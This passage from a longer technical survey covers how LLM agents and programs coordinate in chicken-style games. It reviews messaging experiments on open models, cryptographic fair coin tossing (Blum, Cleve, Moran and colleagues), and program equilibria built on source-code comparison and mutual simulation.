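| Model | Switched actions, without and with messages | Yielded, without and with messages | Points a round, without and with messages |
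|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.5% → 12.6% | 50% → 92% | 1.70 → 2.92 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 98.5% → 19.1% | 50% → 81% | 1.84 → 2.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% → 25.8% | 70% → 82% | 2.64 → 2.74 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 42.5% → 30.3% | 77% → 83% | 2.81 → 2.87 |

Messages raised the players' earnings by getting them to yield together, not by getting them to take turns. Averaged over the four models, the share of rounds in which both yielded rose from 48% to 75%, crashes fell from 25% to 6%, and rounds in which exactly one player yielded fell from 27% to 18%. However, when the prompt described Snowdrift as a social situation, messages made Falcon switch more often.

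Part of the effect on Qwen may have come simply from the extra text. Lorè and colleagues replayed its decisions from all four games, keeping the history fixed and changing only the latest message. Compared with no message, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points. A few irrelevant statements, such as that grass is green, lowered it by 7.4 points. But the same statements raised it by 8.2 points when they appeared as a message from the partner, so the content and the apparent source mattered too. The partner's latest message had almost no immediate effect on Granite, so the large change in Granite's play probably built up over several rounds.

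Another test suggests that Qwen still had a habit of alternating, even when it rarely showed it. In the prisoner's dilemma with messages, Lorè and colleagues removed a component of the model's internal activity that distinguishes messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones, and the rate of switching rose from 6% to 70%. The model was still confident in each choice, so it was alternating rather than choosing at random.

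Talking before play also makes people more cooperative. Sibly and colleagues found that it increased turn-taking and, in games where going straight is always the better action in a single round, ended attempts to beat the other player. In their games, both players got nothing if both yielded, so taking turns was the only good way to cooperate. In Snowdrift, players get the same from yielding together as from taking turns, and they don't need to settle an order to yield together.

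In Game 2, where taking turns has a higher payoff than yielding together, messages would be more useful if the agents used them to settle who goes first. But two copies that write at the same time may both offer to yield or both claim the first good turn.

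## Tossing a fair coin with an opponent who may cheat

Two players who can't agree on who goes first could toss a coin, but if they are in different places, one of them has to toss it and report the result. The other has no good reason to believe it. In Game 2, a player who always claims to have won, and is believed, earns 8 points instead of an average of 5, while the other earns 2. Players who don't trust each other therefore need a shared coin whose result neither can control.

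### Two picks that make one coin

In a jointly controlled lottery, each player secretly picks 0 or 1, and both reveal their picks at the same time. If the picks match, player 1 goes straight and player 2 yields; otherwise the roles reverse. The rule uses the exclusive-or of the two picks, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, credits the idea to Aumann, Maschler and Stearns.

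The lottery is fair if at least one player picks evenly and independently of the other. Suppose player 2 picks 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and player 1 picks 1 with any probability *p*. Then

P(the picks differ) = *p* · 1/2 + (1 − *p*) · 1/2 = 1/2.

A player who picks each option at random with equal probability therefore doesn't need to trust the other. But an opponent who knows that player 1 always picks 1 can win every time. If both players are slightly biased, the toss stays nearly fair. For example, when each picks 1 60% of the time, their picks still differ 48% of the time. The picks must be independent, however. Two copies of a program that draw on the same random numbers would always match, so player 1 would always win.

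The same method works for a weighted coin. In *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), each player picks a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either player picks uniformly at random, every result is equally likely. A result below 0.38 could then stand for one good turn and a higher result for two, giving the weighted toss that balances the roles in Game 2.

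### Blum's coin toss by telephone

Messages rarely arrive at exactly the same moment, and a player who sees the other's pick first can always choose the winning reply. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the players hand in sealed envelopes along with a contract saying what a match and a mismatch mean. Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981) had already shown how to do without the envelopes. His example is a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for their car. In its simplest form, his method has four steps.

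1. Alice picks a large whole number *x* at random and sends Bob *f*(*x*), where *f* is a function they have agreed on.
2. Bob guesses whether *x* is even or odd and tells Alice.
3. Alice sends Bob *x*.
4. Bob calculates *f*(*x*) and checks that it equals the value from step 1.

In chicken, they could agree that Bob goes straight if he guesses right and Alice goes straight otherwise. Alice chooses *x* before Bob guesses whether it is even or odd, but *f*(*x*) acts as a sealed envelope, which cryptographers call a commitment. It must hide from Bob whether *x* is even or odd, and stop Alice from changing that after she hears his guess. If Alice is a program with readable code, she has to choose *x* while running, because Bob could read a number written into her code.

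Blum was not sure that any function would hide whether *x* is even or odd well enough, so he built a commitment from square numbers. Bob multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, and Alice sends the remainder when *x*² is divided by *n*. Suppose *n* is 21 and Alice picks 5. She sends 4, the remainder when 25 is divided by 21. The numbers 2, 16 and 19 would also give 4. A quick calculation sorts the four numbers into two pairs, 5 with 16 and 2 with 19, and Bob guesses which pair contains Alice's number. He can do no better than chance, however powerful his computer, because all four numbers give 4.

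To cheat, Alice would have to claim a number from the other pair, such as 2. But the difference between 5 and 2 is 3, a factor of 21. In general, anyone who knows a number from each pair can easily find the factors of *n*, so Alice can cheat only if she can factor *n*. Blum proposed a 160-digit *n*, which he assumed a thousand of the best computers of 1980 could not factor in five years. Computers can now factor numbers of that size, so the players would need a longer one.

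Bob might also cheat by choosing an *n* for which all the possible numbers fall on the same side, because he would then know the answer. Alice therefore gives him 80 random tests, and the chance that a bad *n* passes them all is 1 in 2⁸⁰.

Kalai and colleagues mention another kind of mathematical envelope. Each player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Only the player who made the number knows how many prime factors it has, and that player can prove it later by revealing them. The players would also need a rule against submitting the same number. Otherwise, Bob could copy Alice's number, wait for her to reveal the factors and then repeat them, and their picks would always match.

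### The player who learns the result first can stop

Once Bob has guessed, Alice knows who has won and Bob doesn't. If she has lost, she can stop replying and blame the connection. If Bob then tosses his own coin and they both abide by the result, Alice wins three times out of four, half the time on the first toss and a quarter of the time on the second. In Game 2, she averages 6.5 points and Bob averages 3.5.

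Blum's remedy was to have the players sign their messages and let a judge, which could be a computer program, make them finish the toss if either complains. Blum noted that Bob could cause trouble too, by claiming that Alice never sent *x* when he had received it and disliked the result.

Without a court, no exchange of messages can remove the advantage completely. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) studied two parties who exchange messages for *r* rounds, one in each direction per round. Each must end with heads or tails, even if the other stops. Suppose that when both follow the rules, their results agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Cleve proved that at least one party then has a practical way to cheat that moves the other's chance of getting heads at least ε/(4*r* + 1) away from 1/2. If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the shift is at least 1/(8*r*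 + 2).

The proof uses the default result each party would choose if the other stopped at a given point. These default results are independent before any messages are sent but agree more often than chance by the end, so at some point one party must know something useful about the result before the other does. A cheater follows the rules up to that point, checks its own default result and, depending on that result, stops either immediately or one message later. Cleve listed 4*r* + 1 cheaters of roughly this kind and showed that their average effect is at least ε/(4*r* + 1), so at least one of them must have an effect that large. None of them breaks any codes, so stronger cryptography doesn't help.

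But more rounds can make the advantage small. Cleve describes a method in which the players toss many coins in turn and the majority decides. If Alice stops, Bob fills in the remaining results at random, so she can avoid only the one toss she has just seen. With *r* rounds, her advantage is roughly proportional to 1/√*r*.

For more than twenty years, nobody knew whether a better method existed. Moran, Naor and Segev (2016), in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, found one by hiding when the result appears. The players first run a joint calculation that picks a round without revealing it to either player. In every round, each player learns one bit with the help of the other's message. The two players' bits are random and unrelated until the secret round, when both players start seeing the final result. If one player stops, the other uses the bit from the round before.

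A cheater gains only by stopping in the secret round, and has to guess which round that is. Earlier bits carry no information about the result, and after the secret round it is too late to change it. Moran and colleagues also randomise who learns the result first, which reduces the possible shift to about 1/(4*r*), or twice Cleve's minimum. Their method assumes that the players can use oblivious transfer, in which one player receives one of several messages without the sender learning which.

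The next table shows how much a player can gain by stopping. In Game 2, winning is worth 6 points more than losing, so each additional percentage point in the chance of winning is worth 0.06 points.

| Way of tossing | Increase in the chance of winning | Value in Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One toss, and Bob tosses his own coin if Alice stops | 25 percentage points | 1.5 |
| Majority of 101 tosses, if Alice stops only at the last one | 2.0 | 0.12 |
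| Moran and colleagues' method with 101 rounds | about 0.25 | 0.015 |
| Cleve's minimum for 101 rounds | 0.12 | 0.007 |

### In chicken, stopping can count as losing

Cleve's limit applies when the remaining player must still end up with a fair coin. Players of chicken don't need that, because they can agree that whoever quits the toss must yield while the other goes straight. Alice then gains nothing by quitting after she has lost, since she would have to yield anyway. If she quits after winning, her payoff in Game 2 falls from 8 to 2.

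Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, give the general version of this rule, in which if one party stops, the other gets its preferred outcome. They point out that Blum's original idea of fairness, which allows a cheater to bias the coin but not in their own favour, was weaker than the one most later cryptographers adopted.

The rule needs no court to enforce it in chicken because it prescribes one of the game's lopsided equilibria, and the winner can take the prize just by going straight. Blum's couple would find the rule harder to enforce. If the car is in Alice's garage and she hangs up, Bob may have won it by the rule, but he still has to get it from her.

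Other ways of handling an unfinished toss reward the loser for stopping. The table shows what a player who has lost the toss gets on average by stopping.

| After the losing player stops | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| That player yields and the other goes straight | 2 | 2 |
| Both randomise separately at the equilibrium rate | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Both yield | 6 | 4 |
| The other player tosses a coin and both obey it | 4.5 | 5 |
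| They start again as often as the loser likes | 7 | 8 |

A loser who finishes the toss gets 2 in both games. Only the first rule gives a loser who stops early no more than 2, so it is the only one that gives the loser no reason to stop.

But both players must agree on who stopped. Suppose Alice has won and sends *x*, but the message gets lost. Bob thinks she has stopped, so he goes straight. Alice knows she has won, so she goes straight too, and they crash. A receipt from Bob wouldn't solve this, because it could also get lost. Chung and colleagues assume that the players post their messages on a public board, such as a blockchain, where everyone can see who failed to post. Without such a board, the toss is still worthwhile in Game 2 if failures are reasonably rare. Even if 40% of tosses ended in a crash, the players would average 3 points each, compared with 2.67 from randomising separately.

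The stopping rule is harder to extend to larger groups, because one member of a coalition can stop on purpose to help the others. Chung and colleagues consider players who each bet on heads or tails. If at least two players have bet on each side, no method can protect every honest player against all the others acting together, even if their only way to cheat is to stop early. Having one player from each side toss a coin for everyone by Blum's method gives a weaker guarantee, that no coalition can cheat in a way that benefits all its members.

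Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, let players value the possible outcomes in any way they like and still find methods that give even majority coalitions no reason to cheat. Branco, Soni and colleagues (2025) study players who want to keep their preferences secret, whereas earlier methods assume preferences are public. In chicken, the stopping rule doesn't require players to disclose their preferences, since each obviously wants the other to yield.

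These results hold only if the cheater's computing power is limited. Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026) show that against cheaters with unlimited computing power, this weaker kind of fairness is no easier to achieve than the stronger kind when honest players are not a majority, as is the case when one of two players cheats.

### A coin from outside

The players could instead use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. They might agree that player 1 yields if the number published at noon is even and player 2 yields if it is odd. They don't have to exchange secrets, and neither can withhold the result from the other.

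In return, they must trust the beacon's operator to choose the number fairly, publish it on time, show both players the same number and not reveal it to either player early. Kalai and colleagues make a similar comparison for a dispute in which the winner gets 3 and the loser 2. An impartial mediator's coin and a pair of sealed envelopes both give each side 2.5 on average, but the envelopes protect a player who picks each option with equal probability, without requiring trust in a mediator.

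Before the number appears, the players must settle which number counts and what it means. If Alice could choose afterwards which of three published numbers to use, she would win seven times out of eight. Any commitment that the opponent can see, including each player's program, must also be final before the number appears, or before the toss if the players toss a coin themselves. Otherwise, the player who loses the toss could submit a new program that always goes straight, and if the winner could read it and still change their own choice, the winner would do best to yield. Neither player has to promise to obey the coin, however, because obeying it is already an equilibrium.

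The players can also combine a beacon with their own picks. Each player commits to a 0 or a 1, the beacon publishes a bit, and then both players reveal their picks. Player 1 yields if the sum of the three bits is odd. The result is fair if any one of the three is honest, even if the other two work together, as long as a player who refuses to reveal must yield. Three separate parties can also avoid Cleve's limit. Moran and colleagues note that completely fair methods exist when a majority of the parties are honest and all of them can broadcast messages.

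A slow calculation offers another way around the limit, because Cleve's cheater has to know something about the result before deciding whether to stop. Suppose each player must publish a number within a minute, and the result comes from a calculation on both numbers that takes any computer at least an hour. Neither player can work out before the deadline which number to send or whether to withhold it. If one player sends nothing, both players can run the calculation on the other player's number alone. This is safe only if neither player has a secret way to do the calculation much faster.

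### Private recommendations without a mediator

All these coins are public, so in Game 1 they can't produce the extra payoff that comes from private recommendations. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) showed that two players can also replace a mediator who gives each of them private advice. The paper calls one player the Preparer and the other the Chooser.

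For the best symmetric device in Game 1, the players start with this public list.

| Row | Preparer | Chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yield | Yield |
| 2 | Yield | Yield |
| 3 | Go straight | Yield |
| 4 | Yield | Go straight |

Mutual yielding appears twice because it should have probability 1/2. The players then pick a row without either learning the other's entry.

1. The Preparer shuffles the rows, encrypts every entry separately and sends the encrypted list to the Chooser.
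2. The Chooser picks a row at random. The Chooser then takes the Preparer's entry from that row, disguises it by changing the encryption but not the content, and sends it back.
3. The Preparer decrypts this entry, which is the Preparer's recommendation. The Preparer then reveals all the Chooser's entries in their shuffled order, along with the random numbers used to encrypt them.
4. The Chooser reads the entry in the chosen row and checks it against the encrypted version.

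The Preparer knows how the rows were shuffled but not which one the Chooser picked. The Chooser knows the position of the row but can't read the Preparer's entry in it. If the Chooser's entry is "yield", it could come from any of three rows, and the Preparer also yields in two of them. The Chooser therefore judges that the Preparer will yield with probability 2/3, as it would if a mediator had given the advice.

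Either player might cheat, for example by encrypting a different list. Each player therefore proves, without revealing the shuffle or the chosen row, that they followed the procedure. The whole exchange takes five messages.

Dodis and colleagues prove that players can get the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium in this way if secure two-party computation is possible and neither player has enough computing power to break it. The resulting equilibrium is slightly weaker, because a player might gain a negligible amount by cheating, for instance by guessing a secret key. This matters for the device in the table, where even the smallest leak can lead a player told to yield to disobey.

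A player who catches the other cheating or stopping early holds them to their minimax payoff. This deters cheating because no correlated equilibrium gives a player less than that. Dodis and colleagues acknowledge that in some games this may be an empty threat, since carrying it out can also hurt the punisher. In chicken, the punishment is to go straight, which the punisher would want to do anyway if the cheater yields.

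The threat deters stopping early more strongly here than in an ordinary coin toss. The Preparer learns a recommendation first and could stop after the decryption in step 3. In Game 1, a Preparer told to yield expects 4.67 points if it continues but gets 2 if it stops. With a public coin, the loser gets 2 points whether it continues or stops.

Blume also does without a mediator, but relies on players sometimes failing to understand each other instead of on encryption. Pam is a physician and Leo is a lawyer, and each has a 2/3 chance of understanding the other's jargon. They play a version of chicken that pays 4 each if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. Each publicly sends one of two technical terms at random. A player who understands both terms uses them as a jointly controlled lottery to decide whether to yield, and a player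 who doesn't understand both yields.

If both players understand, exactly one of them yields. If only one understands, the other yields, and the one who understands goes straight if the lottery picks them and yields if it doesn't. If neither understands, both yield. Each player goes straight alone a third of the time and both yield a third of the time, as in Aumann's three-way draw. Each averages 3.67 points, compared with 3.5 from an ordinary jointly controlled lottery. The method works only if neither player knows what the other understands. If Pam could tell that Leo did not understand, she would go straight, so programs would have to keep the ability to understand out of their readable code.

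Neither method can get the players of Game 1 the 6 points each would earn if both yielded. Dodis and colleagues point out that no exchange of messages before the game can enforce that outcome.

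## Programs that read each other and obey a joint coin

Programs that read each other's source code can hold both players of Game 1 to yielding, which messages before the game can't do. Each designer submits the same short program, which compares the two source codes, yields if they match and goes straight if they don't. Two copies both yield, so each player earns 6. A player who submits a different program faces an opponent that goes straight, and earns 2 by yielding or 0 by crashing.

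Private recommendations couldn't achieve this, because a player could disobey without changing what the other did. Here, a player who switches to a different program changes what the other does and loses at least 4 points. The players don't need a coin or labels, since both copies take the same action.

### What matching texts can enforce

Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result. His program stores an agreed action for each player and a punishment for each player who might deviate. It compares every other program's text with its own. If they all match, it takes its own player's agreed action. If one differs, it takes the stored punishment, which holds that program's owner to the minimax payoff. The agreed actions can be random, such as going straight with probability one in six. Players can therefore get any payoffs they could reach by randomising separately, as long as each gets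 at least their minimax payoff.

In Game 2, the best equal payoff of this kind is 4.17, which players get if each goes straight one time in six. A player can no longer exploit this arrangement by always going straight, because the other program would detect the different text and go straight as well. But the payoff is less than the 5 that a fair coin gives, because the programs make their random draws separately and so both yield 69% of the time and crash 3% of the time.

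Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, points out that Tennenholtz's programs can coordinate only by testing whether their texts match. To earn 5 each in Game 2, they also need a random result that both can see.

### The commitment theorem

Kalai and colleagues built a jointly controlled lottery into the players' commitments. They study commitment devices, which are broader than programs. A device could be a lawyer, a contract or a newspaper advertisement, as long as it picks an action for every device the other player might use.

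A device responds to the other player's device, not to the action it produces, because promises about actions can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. In chicken, if each player promises to do the opposite of the other, the promises don't determine which one yields.

In the theorem, each device has three parts:

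1. a description of a lottery over the outcomes of the game, such as "each player wins half the time";
2. a number between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback action.

If both devices describe the same lottery, they combine the two numbers as in a jointly controlled lottery, and the result picks the outcome. If the descriptions differ, each device takes its fallback action. In equilibrium, both players describe the same lottery, choose their numbers at random and use a fallback that holds the other player to the minimax payoff. A player then gains nothing by changing their number, and changing the lottery triggers the other player's fallback.

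Kalai and colleagues conclude that one set of devices is enough to reach every pair of payoffs that a lottery could produce, as long as each player gets at least the minimax payoff. The set also includes devices that let a player choose an action without committing to anything, and the other player's device can't see which action the player chose.

In Game 2, the payoff pairs that the theorem covers fill a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (8, 2) and (2, 8). A fair coin gives (5, 5), the midpoint of the longest side. Kalai and colleagues get the same triangle from a very different game, in which two players can fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. A coin toss alone would not help, because fighting is always the better action and the loser would fight anyway. Commitment devices bind the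 loser to relinquish, so each player can average 5.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's because the players randomise at a different point. Tennenholtz's programs can make random draws while they run, but neither program can read the other's draw. He considered only players who choose their programs without randomising, and left mixtures of programs for later work. Kalai and colleagues' devices are deterministic, and the players randomise when they choose which device to submit. Each submitted device therefore contains its player's random number, which the other device can use.

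### A program for Game 2

Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) turned this construction into ordinary computer programs. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar method in which each designer writes a random string of bits, called a seed, into their program's source code. The programs combine their seeds by exclusive-or, as players do with their picks in a jointly controlled lottery. One bit is enough for a single round of Game 2.

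```
seed = 0        (or 1, which the designer picks at random)

If the other program's text differs from this one,
ignoring the seeds:
    go straight.                      (fallback action)

Otherwise, compare the two seeds.
    If they match:   player 1 goes straight, player 2 yields.
    If they differ:  player 2 goes straight, player 1 yields.
```

If player 1's seed is 1 and player 2's is 0, the seeds differ, so player 2 goes straight. Both programs compute this from the same two texts, so they reach the same result without sending messages. Exactly one of them yields. Before the designers pick their seeds, each player's expected payoff is 5 points.

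The comparison has to ignore the seeds. If it required the whole texts to match, two programs could pass only if they had the same seed, and player 1 would win every time. Player 1 would also win every time if both designers downloaded the same program and forgot to replace its seed. The program should also check that the other seed is a single 0 or 1. Otherwise, a designer could hide extra instructions in the part of the text that the comparison skips.

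The two seeds determine the winner, and the loser would rather have submitted the same program with the other seed, so no particular pair of these programs is a program equilibrium. The designers are in equilibrium when each picks a seed at random, which Duclaux and colleagues call a mixed program equilibrium.

The method also works for larger groups. Istrate considers a puzzle in which twenty people can each submit their name for a prize, but nobody wins unless exactly one name arrives. If each submits independently with probability 1/20, the best choice when all use the same probability, each has a 1.9% chance of winning. If each picks a random whole number from 0 to 19, they can add the numbers, divide by 20 and use the remainder to choose the one person who submits, which gives each a 5% chance. Istrate's version for two players is much like the program above, except that the players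 exchange random bits while the programs are running.

### What each side has to check

The joint coin depends on four things, and reading the other program's code is enough to check only two of them.

| What has to be right | What happens in Game 2 if it is wrong and nobody notices | Can a reader of the code check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | A program that always goes straight averages 4 against one that obeys the coin, which averages 1 | Yes |
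| The way the seeds are combined | If the programs disagree about who wins when the seeds match, they both go straight half the time and both yield half the time, for 2 each | Yes |
| The role labels | If both programs run as player 1, they again take the same action every time, for 2 each | Not if the label comes from outside |
| The timing of the seeds | A designer who picks a seed after reading the other wins every time, 8 to 2 | No |

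Comparing the programs' texts checks the rule and the way the seeds are combined, because the texts contain both. But the labels usually come from the computer that runs the programs. Tennenholtz's programs read their labels from a variable, and Fortnow's receive the two source codes in a fixed order. The people who design the two programs have to trust whoever assigns the labels.

They could avoid this by putting the labels in the source code too. Suppose each designer adds a second random string as a name, and the program whose name comes first alphabetically counts as player 1. Neither designer gains by choosing a name that sorts early, because the coin is fair to both roles. With names of 20 random bits, the names would match only about once in a million games, and both programs could yield when that happened.

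The timing of the seeds is harder to check, because a seed that a designer chose late looks like any other. The designers need evidence from outside the code, such as a deadline before which nobody can read either program. They could also commit to their seeds first and reveal them later, as in a coin toss by telephone.

All of this assumes that the code each side reads is the code that runs. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), this can fail if the other side is unable to inspect all of the code, or if the owner changes it after the inspection. The damage depends on the game. In Game 1, a designer who secretly replaces the program after the check can go straight against an opponent who yields, and earn 7 instead of 6. In Game 2, a designer who replaced the program after losing the toss would only turn a payoff of 2 into a crash. The players of Game 2 therefore need readable code to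 agree on a coin, but not to make the loser obey.

Duclaux and colleagues call the assumption that programs can read each other in full a strong one. In practice, an outsider can often send queries to an AI model but not look inside it. The joint-coin program couldn't work with queries alone, because it has to find the other program's seed in that program's text. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes a similar objection to conditional commitments in general, and adds that different ways of implementing them may be incompatible.

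### Ways to defect

The next table shows what happens in Game 2 when one designer submits the joint-coin program with a random seed and the other tries something else.

| What the defecting designer does | Defector's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: submits the joint-coin program | 5 | 5 |
| Submits a program that always goes straight | 0 | 0 |
| Submits a program that obeys the coin only after winning | 0 | 0 |
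| Submits a program that always yields | 2 | 8 |
| Passes the check, then overrides the program after losing | 4 | 1 |
| Picks a seed that isn't random, without seeing the other | 5 | 5 |
| Picks a seed after reading the other | 8 | 2 |

If a designer wrote a program that ignored lost tosses, its text would differ from the agreed one, and the other program would always go straight, even after losing the toss. The designer's program would therefore do no better than one that always goes straight. Even if the designer could intervene after the programs had compared texts, ignoring a lost toss would lower the designer's average from 5 to 4.

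Always going straight earns 8 against a player who gives way, but the joint-coin program doesn't give way. A program that fails the comparison can do no better than yield and earn 2.

Choosing a seed late is the only defection in the table that benefits the defector, and no test that the other program can run will detect it. A designer with even a one-in-ten chance of seeing the other seed before choosing would average 5.3 points, and the other designer would average 4.7.

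This makes it risky to use the same program twice. Once a program has played in public, the next opponent can read its seed and choose the winning reply. Publishing a draft for inspection carries the same risk. Each game therefore needs a new seed, which the designer should add last. In practice, both designers can publish their programs with the seeds left blank, inspect each other's programs, and then hand in their seeds at the same time.

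### Choosing the fallback action

The joint-coin program above goes straight when the other program fails the comparison, so it will crash into any opponent that always goes straight. A version that yielded instead would avoid the crash and earn 2. But an opposing designer who knew this would submit a program that always goes straight, and earn 8 instead of 5.

If two designers each expect the other to give way, both may submit programs that make fixed demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Each side has a favourite time, worth 3 to itself and 1 to the other, and a third time is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different times, there is no meeting and both sides get nothing. One possible program demands its own side's favourite time unless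 the other program is fixed on a different favourite, in which case it accepts that time. A designer who thinks the other side will probably submit this program does best to submit a fixed demand. If both designers think so, their demands clash and no meeting takes place.

Going straight as a fallback prevents this only if the other designer expects it. If the other program is already fixed on going straight, the threat can't change what it does, and the player crashes and loses the 2 points it would have earned by yielding. Suppose some opponents are fixed on going straight, and the rest read the published rule and choose their best reply. A program that falls back to yielding earns 2 against everyone, because the flexible opponents go straight too. A program that falls back to going straight earns 5 against flexible opponents and 0 against fixed ones, so it does better on average if fewer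 than 60% of opponents are fixed.

This is another reason to publish the rule before the seeds. The fallback action can deter the other designer only if they know it in advance, but they must not know the seed.

The fallback can also be a mixture of the two actions. If the program goes straight with probability *g* when the comparison fails, a defector who always goes straight averages 8(1 − *g*), and one who always yields averages 4(1 − *g*) + 2*g* = 4 − 2*g*. Both are below the fair coin's average of 5 if *g* is above 3/8, so going straight 40% of the time is enough to deter defection from a fair coin. Against an opponent that always goes straight, the program then averages 1.2, instead of the 0 it would get if its fallback were always to go straight.

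| Chance that the fallback goes straight | Most that a defector can earn | What the program earns against an opponent fixed on going straight | Stable coins (player 1's chance of winning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | None |
| 40% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 47% to 53% |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 33% to 67% |
| 67% | 2.67 | 0.67 | 11% to 89% |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 0% to 100% |

A mild fallback has to be unpredictable. If the program takes its random draw from a number in its source code, a defector's program can read the number and do the opposite. The defector then earns 8 when the fallback yields and 2 when it goes straight, so the fallback has to go straight more than half the time to deter defection from a fair coin. Kalai and colleagues faced the same difficulty in games where even the harshest punishment is a random mixture. In chicken, the harshest punishment is to go straight, so a program that uses it has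 no random draw to hide.

An even smaller threat is enough in Game 1, because mutual yielding is worth 6 to each player and going straight against a player who yields is worth only 7. If the opponent can't predict the draw, a fallback that goes straight slightly more than one time in seven makes every defection worth less than 6.

A mild fallback also limits the damage from honest mistakes. Cooper and colleagues call programs that compare texts extremely fragile, because slightly different versions of the same program will fail to recognise each other. In Game 2, if both programs fall back to going straight, a stray space in one copy would make them crash. If each went straight only 40% of the time, they would still average 3.84. Programs can avoid the problem by judging each other on behaviour instead of text.

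### Unfair coins are stable too

The same construction can enforce a very unequal coin. Suppose each designer picks a whole number from 0 to 99 as a seed. The programs add the two numbers and divide by 100, and player 2 goes straight only if the remainder is 0, so player 1 wins 99 times in 100. In Game 2, player 1 averages 7.94 and player 2 averages 2.06.

Player 2 still does best to submit this program, because any other program would make player 1's program go straight, leaving player 2 with a payoff of at most 2. The seeds are random and neither player can shift the odds of the toss, so the unfairness comes from the rule, which both players can read.

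With a fallback of going straight, the coin's odds can be as unequal as the players like. Even at 100 to 0, player 2 gets exactly the minimax payoff of 2 and gains nothing by defecting. This extreme case no longer holds in Fortnow's model, where each step of computation slightly reduces the player's payoff, because player 2 would prefer a program that yields immediately without reading anything. But if that reduction is small enough, a tiny chance of winning restores player 2's incentive to run the program that reads the other and obeys the coin.

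The rule can also be wasteful. Two programs could follow a coin that makes them both go straight 60% of the time and otherwise picks a winner fairly. Each player would average 2, the same as from defecting. Without readable code, the players of Game 2 would accept a signal that made them crash half the time, so the stronger threat that readable code allows can keep them following an even worse rule.

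A milder threat narrows the range of unfair coins, as the table of fallbacks shows. If both programs go straight 40% of the time when the comparison fails, a player who expects less than 4.8 from the coin will defect, so neither player's chance of winning can be below 47%. This protects the weaker player only if both sides have accepted the mild fallback, and a player who wants a 99-to-1 coin will propose a harsh fallback along with it.

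Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that players need a lot of coordination to settle on one of so many equilibria. They compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stack of possible contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but quite likely to if they can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding. Talking also lets each side bargain over what the odds should be.

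They also suggest offering only devices that lead to efficient or fair outcomes. Suppose a platform for Game 2 accepts three programs: the fair joint coin with a fallback of going straight, one that always goes straight and one that always yields. The table shows the average payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Joint coin | Always go straight | Always yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint coin | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
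| Always go straight | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| Always yield | 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 4, 4 |

The lopsided equilibria, in which one player always goes straight and the other always yields, still exist. But neither player has a good reason to choose the program that always goes straight, because the joint coin earns just as much against either fixed program and 5 instead of 0 against another joint coin. If both players rule out always going straight for this reason, the joint coin is the better choice whatever the other does. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a divorcing couple can each hire a lawyer who cooperates only with lawyers of the same type. Hiring such a lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both do it, the lawyers cooperate.

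This argument depends on the menu containing only one coin. If the platform also accepted the 99-to-1 coin, player 1 would prefer that one and player 2 would prefer the fair one. If each submitted their favourite, the texts would differ and both programs would go straight.

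## Programs that simulate each other with shared randomness

A program that compares texts can treat another program as a defector because of a stray space. If it instead runs the other program and responds to what it does, two programs that act alike get the same treatment, however they are written. Cooper and colleagues point out that this also works for programs that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

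If both programs do this, however, they never finish. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple remedy for the prisoner's dilemma, which also works in Game 1:

```
With a small probability ε:
    yield.
Otherwise:
    run the other program against this one,
    and take the same action as it does.
```

Each time one of two such programs runs, it yields with probability ε without running anything else, which ends the chain of simulations. The chance of at least *k* simulations is (1 − ε)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so the programs are certain to stop eventually. On average there are (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or nine if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain yields and all the others copy it, so both players yield and earn 6.

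Defecting lowers a player's average payoff. Suppose player 2 submits a program that goes straight with probability *d*. Player 1's program copies a sample of that program's behaviour, so it goes straight with probability (1 − ε)*d*. If ε is 0.1, player 2's average payoff is 6 − 2.6*d* − 2.7*d*², which is highest when *d* is 0. A program that always goes straight averages only 0.7.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Like tit for tat, it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. In Game 1 it therefore earns 6 against a program that always yields, when it could earn 7 by going straight. The interviewer in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), found this disappointing. Oesterheld replied that an expert might have a reason for submitting a program that always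 yields. The expert might have picked it at random from a series of programs, in which the first always yields and each later one yields only to programs that yield to the one before it. A program that exploited the first would then risk punishment from the second.

### Why the opposite rule doesn't produce turn-taking

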